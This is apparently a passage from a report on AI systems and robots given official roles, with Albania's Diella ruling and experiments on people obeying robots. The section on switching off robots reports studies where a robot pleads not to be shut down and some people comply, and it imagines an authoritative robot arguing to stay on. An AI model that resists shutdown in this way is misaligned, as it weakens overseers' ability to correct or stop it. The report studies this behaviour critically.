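The Albanian court can review a legal rule without waiting for it to harm someone, but only if the rule is general. The passages about Diella addressed only the prime minister, so the court could not review them this way.

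The court can also settle disputes between state bodies over who holds which power. The opposition's complaint that the president had intruded on the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament resembled such a dispute, but the 39 members needed standing, the right to bring the case. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that they lacked it because they had not identified any constitutional power of their own that the decrees infringed.

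Finally, the court can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that the rules about who may become a minister did not apply to Diella. The decrees had not appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers, and Diella was a computer program with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. According to passages of the judgment quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it was not a ministry either, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own.

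Opposition members had argued that software could not be a minister. The judges found that Rama's AI had never legally become one. The opposition lost partly for that reason, and Rama's decrees stood.

The other half of the ruling covers AI more generally. The court said that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, which come from the constitution and the law and stay with the officials who hold them. Those officials also keep the responsibility and cannot use technology as an excuse for avoiding it. Where AI helps to exercise public power, the judges called for a clear and predictable legal basis, human oversight, data protection, safeguards against discrimination and cyberattack, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data.

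If a future version of Diella scored the bids for a bridge and a losing firm thought its score was wrong, the firm's dispute would, on the court's reasoning, be with the officials who had the legal power to award the contract. They could not answer that Diella had decided, because Diella would have had no legal power to do so. In 2025 the opposition asked whether the police would have to arrest the programmer if the minister helped a fraud, and the court's reasoning partly answers that question.

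It is less clear how much force these principles have. The court annulled nothing, did not order AKSHI to add any safeguard, and was describing a procurement system that was still unfinished. A judge who agreed with the result thought the court should have stopped once it found that the passages were not general rules. The majority went on to consider grounds that the members of parliament had not raised, and the judge feared that its conclusions might block later cases on the same points.

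Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have heard the case in full and struck out the passages. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), they argued that a minister must be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that presenting software as a minister conflicts with the law on how the government is organised, and so is more than a matter of image.

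The judges disagreed about whether an empty title can do legal harm. The majority reasoned that a title without power changes nothing the court can review. The dissenters were more concerned with what the government was telling people. They have a point, since a small company that receives advice from "Minister Diella" can't reasonably be expected to know that the sender has the same legal status as a web page.

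In February 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court barred the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, from carrying out her duties after SPAK accused her of violating equal treatment in public tenders. Balluku could lose her post and, if parliament lifted her immunity, her liberty, but these threats would have no effect on an AI minister like Diella.

### Bulgaria's robot adviser

Bulgaria tried almost the reverse in June 2026, with a physical humanoid robot and a much lower title. At Webit, a technology conference in Sofia, the innovation minister, Ivan Vasilev, asked a humanoid named Robert to become his adviser. The robot accepted and told the minister that his leadership made his position "more important than ever". It is unclear whether someone wrote the reply beforehand.

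Robert became the first member of an informal advisory council that will consist entirely of AI systems. The council is meant to offer long-term views on policy and suggest better questions. BNT's *Ivan Vasilev hired an advisor who never sleeps and never lobbies* (2026) reports that the council has no authority to make decisions or replace anyone, and that Vasilev promised to keep setting the direction himself.

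Like Diella, Robert therefore has no legal power, but the Bulgarian ministry said so on the first day, while Albanians had to wait for a court to say it. The council could still shape policy if Vasilev came to follow its recommendations without much thought. The ministry expects the council's members to be free of political interests and institutional bias, but Robert complimented the minister who had just appointed it, which casts some doubt on its independence.

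### Sophia, Mika and the robots at the UN

Sophia is the best-known humanoid with an official honour. The Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics first switched it on in 2016. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it was granting the robot citizenship. The company's founder, David Hanson, said the news surprised him. A month later, the United Nations Development Programme named Sophia its first Innovation Champion for Asia and the Pacific.

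Citizenship is a legal status, not an office, so even a robot that truly had it would gain no power over other people. Commentators asked whether Sophia could now vote or marry, and whether switching it off would count as killing, which are questions about legal personhood for machines. Critics noted that the robot seemed to have more freedom than Saudi women, since it appeared in public without a headscarf. Sophia's work was to appear at events and give interviews, and its software chose many of its replies from a branching script.

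In 2023 Sophia was one of nine humanoids at a press conference during the UN's AI for Good summit. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robots Tell UN They Would Make Better World Leaders* took its headline from Sophia's answer that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently and effectively than people because they lack human biases and emotions. Grace, a healthcare robot, said it would not replace any jobs, and Ai-Da, a robot artist, called for urgent discussion of the dangers of AI. None of the nine held a post at the UN, and their only task at the event was to answer reporters' questions.

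Sophia's answer is a poor guide to whether robots would govern well. A company that builds and markets humanoids has an obvious reason to like the answer, which contains no evidence about any decision Sophia has made. Others have promoted AI in the same way. Diella's speech to parliament contained a promise of decisions free of prejudice and favouritism, and Robert's ministry praised AI advisers for having no political interests. A machine may well have no relatives to favour, but it can pick up biases from its data or instructions, and its owners have their own interests.

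Hanson Robotics also built Mika, which the drinks company Dictador appointed as its "experimental CEO". In interviews, Mika's answers describe its decisions as "devoid of personal bias". IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot CEO Takes the Lead at Rum Company* lists the job's duties as identifying potential clients and selecting artists to design rum bottle labels. According to Dictador's website, Mika will also sit on the board and speak for the company to members of an online organisation linked to one of its projects.

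Choosing an artist is a real decision because it determines who gets paid work. If Dictador followed Mika's choices without question, the robot would have affected someone's income more than Diella is known to have done through public tenders. But a chief executive normally hires and dismisses staff, controls budgets and answers to the owners for the results, and none of the tasks Dictador announced required Mika to do any of this. In the announcement, Dictador did not mention any employees who would have to take orders from Mika.

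## Do people do what a robot tells them?

People often do what a robot tells them, but usually less readily than they obey a person. In laboratory experiments, about half of the volunteers kept working at a dull task because a robot told them to. In a staged fire, people followed a robot that had got lost a few minutes earlier. Outside the laboratory, people have ignored robots that asked for much less.

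The laboratory results are hard to interpret because a researcher had usually put the robot in charge, so the volunteers may have been obeying the researcher rather than the robot.

### Renaming files for a robot

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), a study at the University of Manitoba in Canada, tested whether a robot could keep people at a job they wanted to leave. Volunteers sat at a computer and changed the endings of file names from .jpg to .png by hand, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system. The researchers told them three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough. The session ended after 80 minutes for anyone who never insisted on leaving.

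Half of the volunteers worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other half under a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. If a volunteer tried to quit, the actor or robot responded with up to four increasingly firm prods, starting with a polite request for more data and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." A volunteer who still refused after the last prod could leave.

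Eighty-six percent of the volunteers lasted the full 80 minutes under the actor, compared with 46% under the robot. James Young and Derek Cormier, two of the researchers, say in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that they had expected people to more or less ignore the robot. Instead, volunteers argued with it and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken, but they kept renaming files.

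The groups were apparently small, since the percentages match 12 of 14 people who obeyed the actor and 6 of 13 who obeyed the robot. With so few people, the true share who would obey the robot could be anywhere from about 19% to 75%.

The robot was also less capable than it seemed. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* explains that a hidden operator in the next room controlled its speech and gestures, which robotics researchers call a Wizard of Oz set-up. A light on the robot's chest blinked while the operator worked out a reply, and the researchers told volunteers that the robot was thinking. The experiment therefore shows how people treat a robot they believe is making its own decisions, but not whether software could have argued with them without an operator.

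*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to other machines. The small humanoid kept 46% of people at the task, a disc-shaped Roomba 38%, and a computer server with lights and sound 50%. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether people thought it was acting by itself, and they suspect that its perceived status matters more. With groups this small, they could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the server did as well as the humanoid, which counts against the idea that a humanoid body makes people obey.

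### Giving electric shocks

The prods used in Manitoba came from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. Milgram's volunteers played the part of teachers, and an experimenter told them to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but many volunteers continued to the strongest one. Researchers who repeat the procedure today usually stop at the tenth button, which supposedly delivers 150 volts.

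*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a run of this shortened version in Poland, in which a robot instructed 20 people and a professor instructed another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button 8, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. Konrad Maj, who supervised the experiment, believes it was the first to show that people will hurt someone on a robot's orders.

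Grzyb and colleagues conclude that it made no difference who gave the orders, but a study of 40 people is too small to show this. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. When 18 people out of 20 obey, the interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate of obedience to the robot were only 68%, 18 or more people in a group of 20 would still obey about one time in forty.

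A significance test on groups this small could also miss real differences. Eighteen people obeyed the professor, and the number who obeyed the robot would have had to fall to 11 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small groups. The true obedience rates could differ by up to about 21 percentage points in either direction. A gap as wide as Manitoba's 40 points is therefore unlikely in this procedure, but a gap of 10 or 15 points would fit the data.

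The procedure also makes it hard to detect any difference between how people obey a robot and how they obey a professor, because nearly everyone obeys. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, an experiment that used the same ten buttons and only human experimenters, 35 of 40 people pressed all ten.

### Working under a robot

After its research with electric shocks, the Polish group tested a task closer to office work. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) returned to file renaming, with either a human experimenter or Pepper, the humanoid model from the German supermarket checkout, in charge. The supervisor urged participants to continue if, for example, they paused for more than ten seconds. This time 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human.

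To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap, a researcher would need about 230 people in each group, far more than obedience experiments usually recruit.

The volunteers also worked more slowly for the robot. SWPS University, where the group works, reports that they averaged 82 seconds per file and 224 files under the robot, compared with 23 seconds and 355 files under the human. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. Most likely, a few people who barely worked raised the average time per file. The file counts are probably the better measure, and they suggest that people did about 37% less work under the robot.

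For anyone who wants to use robots as supervisors, how much work people do matters as well as how many obey. Someone can stay at the desk until the end, and count as obedient, while doing very little.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured obedience by how long volunteers kept practising a task. They looked for hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, and when they asked to stop, a coach urged them to continue. The first study covered 60 civilians, ten for each combination of coach (a human, a Nao or a modified Roomba) and setting (in the room or on live video). Participants practised for an average of 21.5 minutes with human coaches and less than 10 minutes with robots.

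A second study used military cadets, who are used to a strict chain of command. They kept going for 27.6 minutes when a human gave the orders and for about 8 to 11 minutes when one of the robots did, so their habit of following orders did not carry over to machines. As in the Manitoba study, the type of robot made little difference.

A robot can also affect people's work just by watching. The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) describes an experiment in which volunteers talked with a robot that was either pleasant or contemptuous, then took an attention test while it stood at the edge of their vision. They improved under the contemptuous robot about as much as people in earlier studies had under human supervisors, but did not improve under the pleasant one. The test was short, though, so the result may not hold over a working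 week, and employees can resign.

### Following a lost robot out of a fire

A staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology produced the most alarming result. The university's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that the 42 volunteers, mostly students, did not know the real purpose of the experiment. Each followed a machine labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.

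While the volunteer was busy behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit up in red, with its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way to a different door, the one the volunteer had come in through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost. Allowing for chance, this implies that at least 87% of people would follow the robot in this situation. Paul Robinette and his colleagues had expected people who saw it get lost to ignore it. In further trials, when the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, people began to doubt it, but some still followed its directions towards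 a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

Researchers call this overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. The team suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, and that people were more inclined to trust it under time pressure. They may be right, but following the robot was also more reasonable than it sounds, because the volunteers did not know where the fire was and the machine had apparently been built for this purpose. Some may also have guessed that the smoke was part of the experiment.

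Overtrust depends heavily on the situation. In the team's earlier tests in virtual environments, people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests the results may have differed because real danger makes people rely on a robot more, or because people are glad to hand over responsibility when the stakes are high.

The presence of other people also affects whether someone follows a robot. The volunteers in 2016 faced the smoke without a crowd around them. In a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people who had to choose between a robot and a crowd running towards a different exit followed the crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020) that people were more likely to go against the crowd if the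 robot explained its directions. Designers can use this finding, but an explanation from a mistaken robot could be just as persuasive.

### Five sources of a robot's power

People complied with the robot in the fire and the robot in the office for different reasons, which French and Raven's five bases of power help to distinguish.

| Base of power | Why people comply | Example with a robot |
|---|---|---|
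| Legitimate | They accept that its position gives it a right to direct them | An "experimenter" tells volunteers to keep renaming files |
| Expert | They think it knows more than they do | An evacuation guide points to an exit |
| Reward | It can give them something they want | A robot hands out gifts or money |
| Coercive | It can punish them | A robot scolds or penalises people for mistakes |
| Referent | They like it, admire it or identify with it | A friendly robot offers advice as an equal |

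The file-renaming studies are the clearest test of legitimate power, because the Nao's only source of power was its position as experimenter. It had no information that the volunteers needed, and it could neither pay nor punish them. The shock experiment also tested legitimate power, while the evacuation robot had expert power as well as an official-looking label.

Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) tested the effect of authority more directly by teaming each participant with one human and one robot. According to McClurg's summary in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), the teammate with authority had significantly more influence, whether human or robot. Based on this result, Hou and colleagues warn in their later review that a robot with power can influence people more than some humans do.

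But authority can also make a robot less persuasive. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat at the University of Toronto had the robot Pepper help 32 volunteers with memory and attention tasks. According to the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Pepper was the experimenter in charge for some volunteers, while for others Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper was a fellow participant who offered suggestions. Pepper was more persuasive as a fellow participant. As the experimenter, it persuaded only about 25% of the men and 45% of the women, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*.

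The Toronto result contradicts the others less than it seems to, because giving an order and changing someone's mind are different tasks. A supervisor can order someone to carry on renaming files, but not to believe that a row of symbols ended on the left. A high position may make it easier to get people to obey and harder to persuade them.

Hou and colleagues report that rewards such as gifts, money and even jokes generally increased a robot's influence. The evidence on punishment is mixed. A robot coach that used harsh language made people exercise harder, though they liked it less. In another study, people made more mistakes when a robot punished them, and they complied less with its punishments than with a human's.

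That is a problem for robots in police-style roles, because police authority rests partly on the power to punish. Authority based on expertise, such as setting a timetable, looks more promising than the authority to issue fines, because people have been content to cede control to a highly effective robot.

### More compliance with less authority

Chang, Rea and colleagues, in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), wanted to know whether a robot could seem authoritative through its behaviour alone, without anyone giving it a position of authority. They first asked 11 researchers how they hide the human operator in Wizard of Oz experiments. Researchers usually keep the robot's conversation simple, its replies evenly timed and its movements regular, and stop it reacting to things it could not plausibly see. Chang and colleagues then designed a robot that did the opposite.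 They reasoned that it might seem unusually capable or controlled by a person, which would make people more inclined to do what it asked.

942 people in Taiwan watched videos of the robot Pepper guiding a visitor around a history museum and imagined themselves as the visitor. In one version, Pepper spoke and moved in a plain, regular way. In the other, it chatted freely, paused for between half a second and five seconds before replying, adjusted its path as it went, and commented on what the visitor was doing behind it. Pepper then made four requests: fill in a questionnaire, walk with it to its charger, donate 1,000 yen to robot research, and listen to an advertisement.

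People who saw the unusual robot agreed to an average of 3.53 out of four requests, compared with 3.42 among those who saw the plain one. But they felt less authority in the room, rating it 3.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.09 in the other group.

Both results can be true because authority is only one reason to comply. Chang and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the unusual behaviours' effect on compliance came through perceived authority. The behaviours lowered the authority rating by about 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with about 0.10 more accepted requests. The behaviours therefore reduced the number of accepted requests by about 0.02 through lower authority and increased it by 0.13 through everything else, for a net gain of 0.11.

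A human manager can produce the same pattern. If a manager stops giving formal orders and starts chatting with the staff, the manager may seem less like a boss, yet more of the staff may agree to work late.

Chang and colleagues are unsure what the "everything else" was. Some people said they had enjoyed the conversation, which suggests that the robot was simply more likeable. The researchers prefer the explanation that their question about "the presence of an authority in the room" measured the museum's authority rather than the robot's. A few participants did say they had to follow the robot because it represented the museum.

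These results deserve little weight because the effects are tiny. The difference between the two robots explains about 0.4% of the variation in how many requests people accepted, and it is barely statistically significant by the usual standard. Participants rated authority after answering the requests, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their answers. The published counts for each request also do not match the published averages, although both show a difference in the same direction.

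The bigger weakness is that participants didn't have to do what they agreed to. If the published counts are right, at least 96% of each group agreed to donate 1,000 yen, but only about two-thirds agreed to walk the robot to its charger. Real museum visitors would surely be more careful with their money.

### Robots in public places

People find it much easier to refuse a robot when its instructions are real and no experimenter is present. Chang and colleagues cite a robot that people ignored when it asked them to keep a safe distance from one another, presumably during the pandemic. They also cite reports of children who refused to let a robot pass when it asked, and then abused it.

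In a third case, a robot guarded food. About 90% of people noticed it, and it discouraged them from taking food, but around 10% took some even though they knew it was watching. A person sitting quietly nearby, without patrolling or watching the food, was a better deterrent.

Hangzhou's claimed 40% fall in some traffic offences looks much better, but human police back up the robots there, sometimes from across the road.

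In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams placed a robot at the exit of a building. It told people to use another way out, followed them closely, spoke in a low, domineering voice and spread its arms to block their path. About 60% complied, although nobody had told them that it had any right to give orders. This may make it the most successful robot without an introduction. Those who complied saw the robot as less aggressive than the others did, so its threatening manner may not have been why they obeyed. They were also asked only to walk to another door, which is a very small favour.

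People probably obey robots more in the laboratory than in public partly because it is harder to refuse there. A pedestrian can walk past a robot without speaking, but a volunteer who wants to stop renaming files has to say so and then resist four prods to continue. People find that awkward even when the experimenter is a small robot with a childlike voice.

### Do laboratory robots borrow their authority?

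Chang and colleagues argue that earlier laboratory robots got their authority from people. A researcher had introduced each robot as an experimenter, a coach or an instructor, and the volunteers accepted that role. If Chang and colleagues are right, the studies show that people obey researchers, and the robot does little more than pass on the researchers' instructions.

*Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* reports that all but three participants agreed to hit a robot with a mallet when a researcher asked them to, including people who did not want to hurt it. Some gave authority as their reason, and others thought it was a necessary part of the experiment. These participants were obeying a person, but someone who would hit a robot for a researcher might well rename files for a robot that the researcher had put in charge.

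Other findings also fit the explanation that people respond to the role. In the Manitoba study, some people attributed the robot's authority to a human. The machine's body made little difference to obedience there or in the study by Haring and colleagues. Chang and colleagues describe an android copy of a famous professor that got people to shred documents and take a USB key from a hidden box, but only if they knew of the professor's achievements.

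The robots did not have all of a researcher's authority, though. In Manitoba, volunteers obeyed the robot about half as often as they obeyed a human in the same role. The researcher's backing was the same in both groups, so the volunteers must have given less weight to the orders because they came from a robot.

Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, came close to a direct test. They gave 44 students a short task, told them the experiment was over and left the room, supposedly to arrange their course credits. Then a robotic table rolled in carrying a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 questions. The table had no face or voice, and a researcher was steering it with a PlayStation controller. Even so, 32 of the 44 students picked up the tablet. They could stop after every 25 questions, and they answered more when the table was 95 centimetres high than when it was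 132 centimetres high.

Most of the students therefore responded to a robot after the experiment had officially ended. But they were still in a university laboratory, waiting for credits from the experimenter, who had just left and had warned them beforehand that they might meet robots there. The experimenter still had some authority over them, though less than usual. A table that drives up to someone's chair is also hard to ignore, so some students may have responded partly out of curiosity.

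Most of the robot's authority in these experiments seems to come from the setting and the people who introduce it, with some influence from its novelty, its apparent expertise and ordinary politeness. Researchers could test this more cleanly by having the same robot make the same request in a laboratory, in a town hall and on a shopping street, with and without someone introducing it.

A government robot would also get its authority from the institution using it, but psychologists have unusually high standing with student volunteers. A housing office that tenants already distrust would give its robot much less authority.

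### People who cannot leave

These experiments are least informative about robots that govern people for years. The laboratory participants were all volunteers, many of them students, and most sessions lasted less than two hours. Novelty could have raised obedience if people wanted to see what the robot would do next, or lowered it if they did not yet take robots seriously.

The volunteers also risked almost nothing by refusing. A tenant who defies a robot at the housing office may lose a home, and for that reason alone we might expect the tenant to obey more readily than a student. But the tenant also has months to learn what the robot fails to notice, compare experiences with neighbours and become angry. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites work in which people mostly followed a robot's advice when they thought little depended on it. If that holds more widely, the high rates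 of obedience in file renaming may not apply to decisions about housing or money.

More laboratory work won't settle how people would respond to a robot with lasting power over them. Ethics rules require researchers to let volunteers leave, which is why the Manitoba team told participants three times that they could, but people usually can't leave a government's authority. Researchers can measure how long someone will rename files for a robot before quitting, but not what that person would do in their third year under a robot that decides whether they keep their home.

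## What does giving a robot a personality change?

Giving a robot a personality clearly changes how much people like it, but there is little evidence that it makes them work harder or better. What the robot says about itself can also make some people reluctant to switch it off, which would be a serious problem if the robot were in charge of people.

### How developers build a persona

Developers build a persona from several pieces of software, and the language model is only one of them.

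A robot's personality begins with a prompt, a written description that the model receives before anyone speaks to the robot. It might describe a patient museum guide who talks in short sentences. Ashok and colleagues recommend that a prompt also cover the robot's task, what it can sense and do, whether it tells people that it is a machine, how it should handle problems, protect privacy and adapt to different users, and what it must never do. They looked at ten recent projects that had reported their prompts. Nine defined the robot's identity, but none described the limits of its body and sensors, and none had the robot disclose that a language model was producing its words. Without a description of its limits, a robot managing a queue might tell a visitor that it has passed her complaint to the manager when it cannot contact the manager.

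The robot also needs a memory. A language model does not store earlier conversations by itself, so other software has to save notes and add the relevant ones to later prompts. UBTech, the company with the border contract at Fangchenggang, sells a companion humanoid, the U1, with this kind of memory system, according to *The UBTECH UWORLD U1 Humanoid Robot Aims To Cure Your Loneliness* (2026).

Speech software then turns the model's text into sound, using a voice the developers choose or, as with Diella, take from an actor. The developers also add matching gestures and facial expressions, since a cheerful sentence would seem odd from a still, blank-faced robot.

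Finally, a separate layer of software chooses the robot's physical actions, such as where it drives and how close it comes to people. Developers have good reason to keep this layer apart from the conversation, because language models sometimes invent facts, and those errors do more damage when they affect how a heavy arm moves.

### The same rule in two voices

Suppose a robot manages the queue at a passport office. Its software applies one rule: if someone stands past the yellow line for three seconds while another person is at the counter, the robot tells them to move behind the line. The language model only chooses how to word that instruction.

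An agreeable robot might say, "Hello! Could you step back behind the yellow line, please? It gives the lady at the counter some privacy." A stern one might say, "You are past the line. Move behind it."

Neither persona can change the three seconds. The office could check this by running the same video through both versions and confirming that they pick out the same people.

The check would fail if the developers also let the language model decide when to apply the rule. If a man says the woman at the counter is his mother, an agreeable model might let him stay, while a stern one might send him back. Some discretion may be good, but whoever wrote the personality would then also be setting the office's policy, perhaps without knowing it.

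The visitors had different experiences under the same rule, because the agreeable robot gave a reason they could question and the stern one gave only an order.

People can be less accepting of a robot that gives orders. Babel and colleagues (2024) ran an online study in which 335 people dealt with a humanoid delivery robot at a lift. The researchers presented the robot as either submissive or assertive, and it then either appealed for priority or demanded it. People accepted the robot less when it went against their expectations by using a command or entering first. But a delivery robot has no particular right to a lift, so the result may not apply to a robot enforcing a queue that everyone accepts.

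### A friendly art teacher and a rude one

*Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agreeable personality motivates people and improves their results. The researchers told 63 volunteers at the University of Hamburg to imagine they were art students taught by a humanoid called NICO. In each of 12 rounds, the volunteer had 30 seconds to draw an object, such as a pizza, while the robot commented and tried to guess the object. A correct guess earned a point.

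Thirty volunteers had an agreeable robot teacher and 33 had a non-agreeable one, which made snide remarks. The researchers created both personalities by prompting the same language model, Vicuna, which is far weaker than current models. They also matched the gestures to each personality. After a wrong guess, the agreeable robot lowered its head and frowned, while the non-agreeable one put its hands to its face and looked angry.

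A separate neural network recognised the drawings and passed its five most likely answers to the language model, which used them in its comments. But the robot's final guess was always the network's top answer, so the rude teacher was just as good at the game as the friendly one.

Volunteers noticed the difference in the robots' manner, rating the agreeable one 3.80 for likeability on a five-point scale and the other 2.48. They also felt somewhat safer with the agreeable one, although both robots had the same body and stood in the same place.

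The agreeable manner had no clear effect on anything else. The groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about motivation. Volunteers with the agreeable teacher scored an average of 6.6 points and the others 6.39. The groups were so small that the agreeable manner could have lowered the average score by almost one drawing or raised it by slightly more than one. People spent about a minute and a half longer with the rude robot, but that could easily be chance.

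Becker and colleagues nevertheless suggest that agreeableness can improve performance, because people who rated their robot as more agreeable tended to score higher. But the higher scores could just as well have led to the higher ratings. Volunteers rated the robot after the game, and both robots behaved more pleasantly when they guessed correctly. Someone who scored ten had seen a lot of nodding, while someone who scored three had seen nine rounds of frowns or angry faces.

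Volunteers also rated the rude robot much lower for emotional stability than the other robot, at 3.45 compared with 5.33 on a seven-point scale. In an earlier online test, 66 people each read a chat with one of the two characters, and they judged the rude one less intelligent even though both guessed the right word in the end. An agency that asks for a strict robot could end up with one that seems volatile and less intelligent. However, the rude character was a sarcastic art teacher, and the Hamburg team did not test a calm, strict official.

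The robot also had little authority. It was called a teacher, but it could not mark anyone's work or send them out of the room. A claimant who depends on a rude robot and has to see it every month may react less calmly than a volunteer who sees it for 15 minutes.

### Can people read a robot's character?

The Hamburg volunteers could tell a supportive robot from a snide one, but many specialists doubt that people can make finer distinctions. At a robotics conference in 2025, Ashok and colleagues asked 27 researchers to discuss robot personas in three groups. The groups gave little support to the idea that users can accurately recognise a robot's personality. One wrote that "subtle cues are often missed" and that neurodivergent people might read them differently. Another thought only extremes are clear, such as a neurotic Roomba.

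Each group filled in one joint questionnaire, so the results amount to three opinions, none from ordinary users. But the results fit the Hamburg result, where the two characters were about as different as a designer could make them.

Missing a subtle cue matters more when the robot has authority. If a traffic robot says "Could you pull over, please?", the driver needs to know whether that is a request or an order. If the designer relies on a slightly firmer tone to mark the difference, some drivers won't be able to tell.

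The groups also discussed how a robot could keep the same character over months, and treated this mainly as a memory problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and without a dated record of past events, it can't behave as if it knows someone. A software update or a rewritten prompt can also change the character. A claimant may think a robot that was warm on Monday and curt on Tuesday is punishing her, even if the office is applying the same rules to her claim.

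Such changes can cause people great distress. In 2023 the company behind the AI companion Replika stopped it from having erotic conversations. Users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for existing customers.

### Switching off a robot that objects

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues tested whether a robot could talk people out of switching it off (*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, 2018). They had 85 people, almost all students, spend about ten minutes with a Nao, the small humanoid from the file-renaming experiments. Each person planned a week of activities with the robot and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with the others. A hidden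 experimenter selected its lines.

The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. Allowing for chance, the true share of people who would leave the robot on after hearing it is between about a sixth and just under half. The plea had more effect than the robot's manner over the previous ten minutes, since whether it had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to the decision.

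Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Others gave more practical reasons, such as being afraid of doing something wrong.

People who switched off the robot despite its objection hesitated for an average of 14 seconds if it had been businesslike and 6 seconds if it had been chatty. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea was more confusing from a robot that had shown no feelings before. But the times varied a lot, so a few very slow people may account for much of the gap.

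A robot in authority could make a stronger case for staying on. If a clerk is about to switch it off and it says that forty people will lose their place in the queue, that may well be true, and it is harder to dismiss than a fear of the dark. Junior staff, or people used to following the robot's instructions, might hesitate longest. The German experiment does not show how often this would happen, because the Nao was not in charge of anyone and the participants had no particular reason to switch it off.

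A clear duty to press the button would probably help. In another experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, researchers repeated Milgram's procedure with a robot as the learner. Every participant gave it the strongest shock when told to, although many were uncomfortable. An instruction from a person can evidently outweigh sympathy for a machine, but it may not always do so. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, found that when a robot's request to stay on conflicted with a request from a human superior, people with a positive attitude towards robots were more likely to go along with the robot.

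Designers can also change how a robot shuts down. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws beside an industrial robot arm that seemed to watch them, then switched it off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, and 17 of these 20 students described this in terms such as "dying". For the other 20, the arm slowly folded itself up before shutting down, and 17 described this neutrally, for example as going to sleep.

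A gentle shutdown would be easier on a caretaker who turns off a robot every evening. But the students also rated the folding arm as more intelligent and more alive. In an older experiment, people took about three times as long to switch off a robot that had seemed clever and agreeable. A gentler shutdown might therefore make people slower to switch the robot off next time. It would also be wrong for an emergency stop, because a robot crushing someone's hand needs to stop at once.

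The simplest precaution is to keep the robot from pleading. A developer who scripts every line can leave pleas out. A language model has learned from many stories about frightened robots, so its prompt has to forbid pleading, and someone has to test whether the robot still does it.

### Could a robot be charismatic?

A persona cannot give a robot a legal position, but Gladden (2014) argues in *The Social Robot as ‘Charismatic Leader’* that it could give a robot what Max Weber called charismatic authority. People obey a charismatic leader because they are devoted to that leader's exceptional holiness, heroism or character. Charismatic authority is a strong form of what French and Raven called referent power.

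Gladden argues that followers need only perceive such qualities in a leader, so a robot would not have to be a hero or a saint. He imagines three kinds of charismatic robot. One attracts followers by its moral superiority, especially if it sacrifices itself for people. Another has knowledge so vast that people find it intoxicating, and the third is sexually or romantically alluring.

He also thinks that people will come to obey such a robot through many small acts, without ever deciding to, and will notice only once they already follow it. Email is one of his examples. In 1983 only 23% of American computer owners thought they would find email very useful. Three decades later it took up as much as a quarter of a manager's working day, and few people could remember choosing this.

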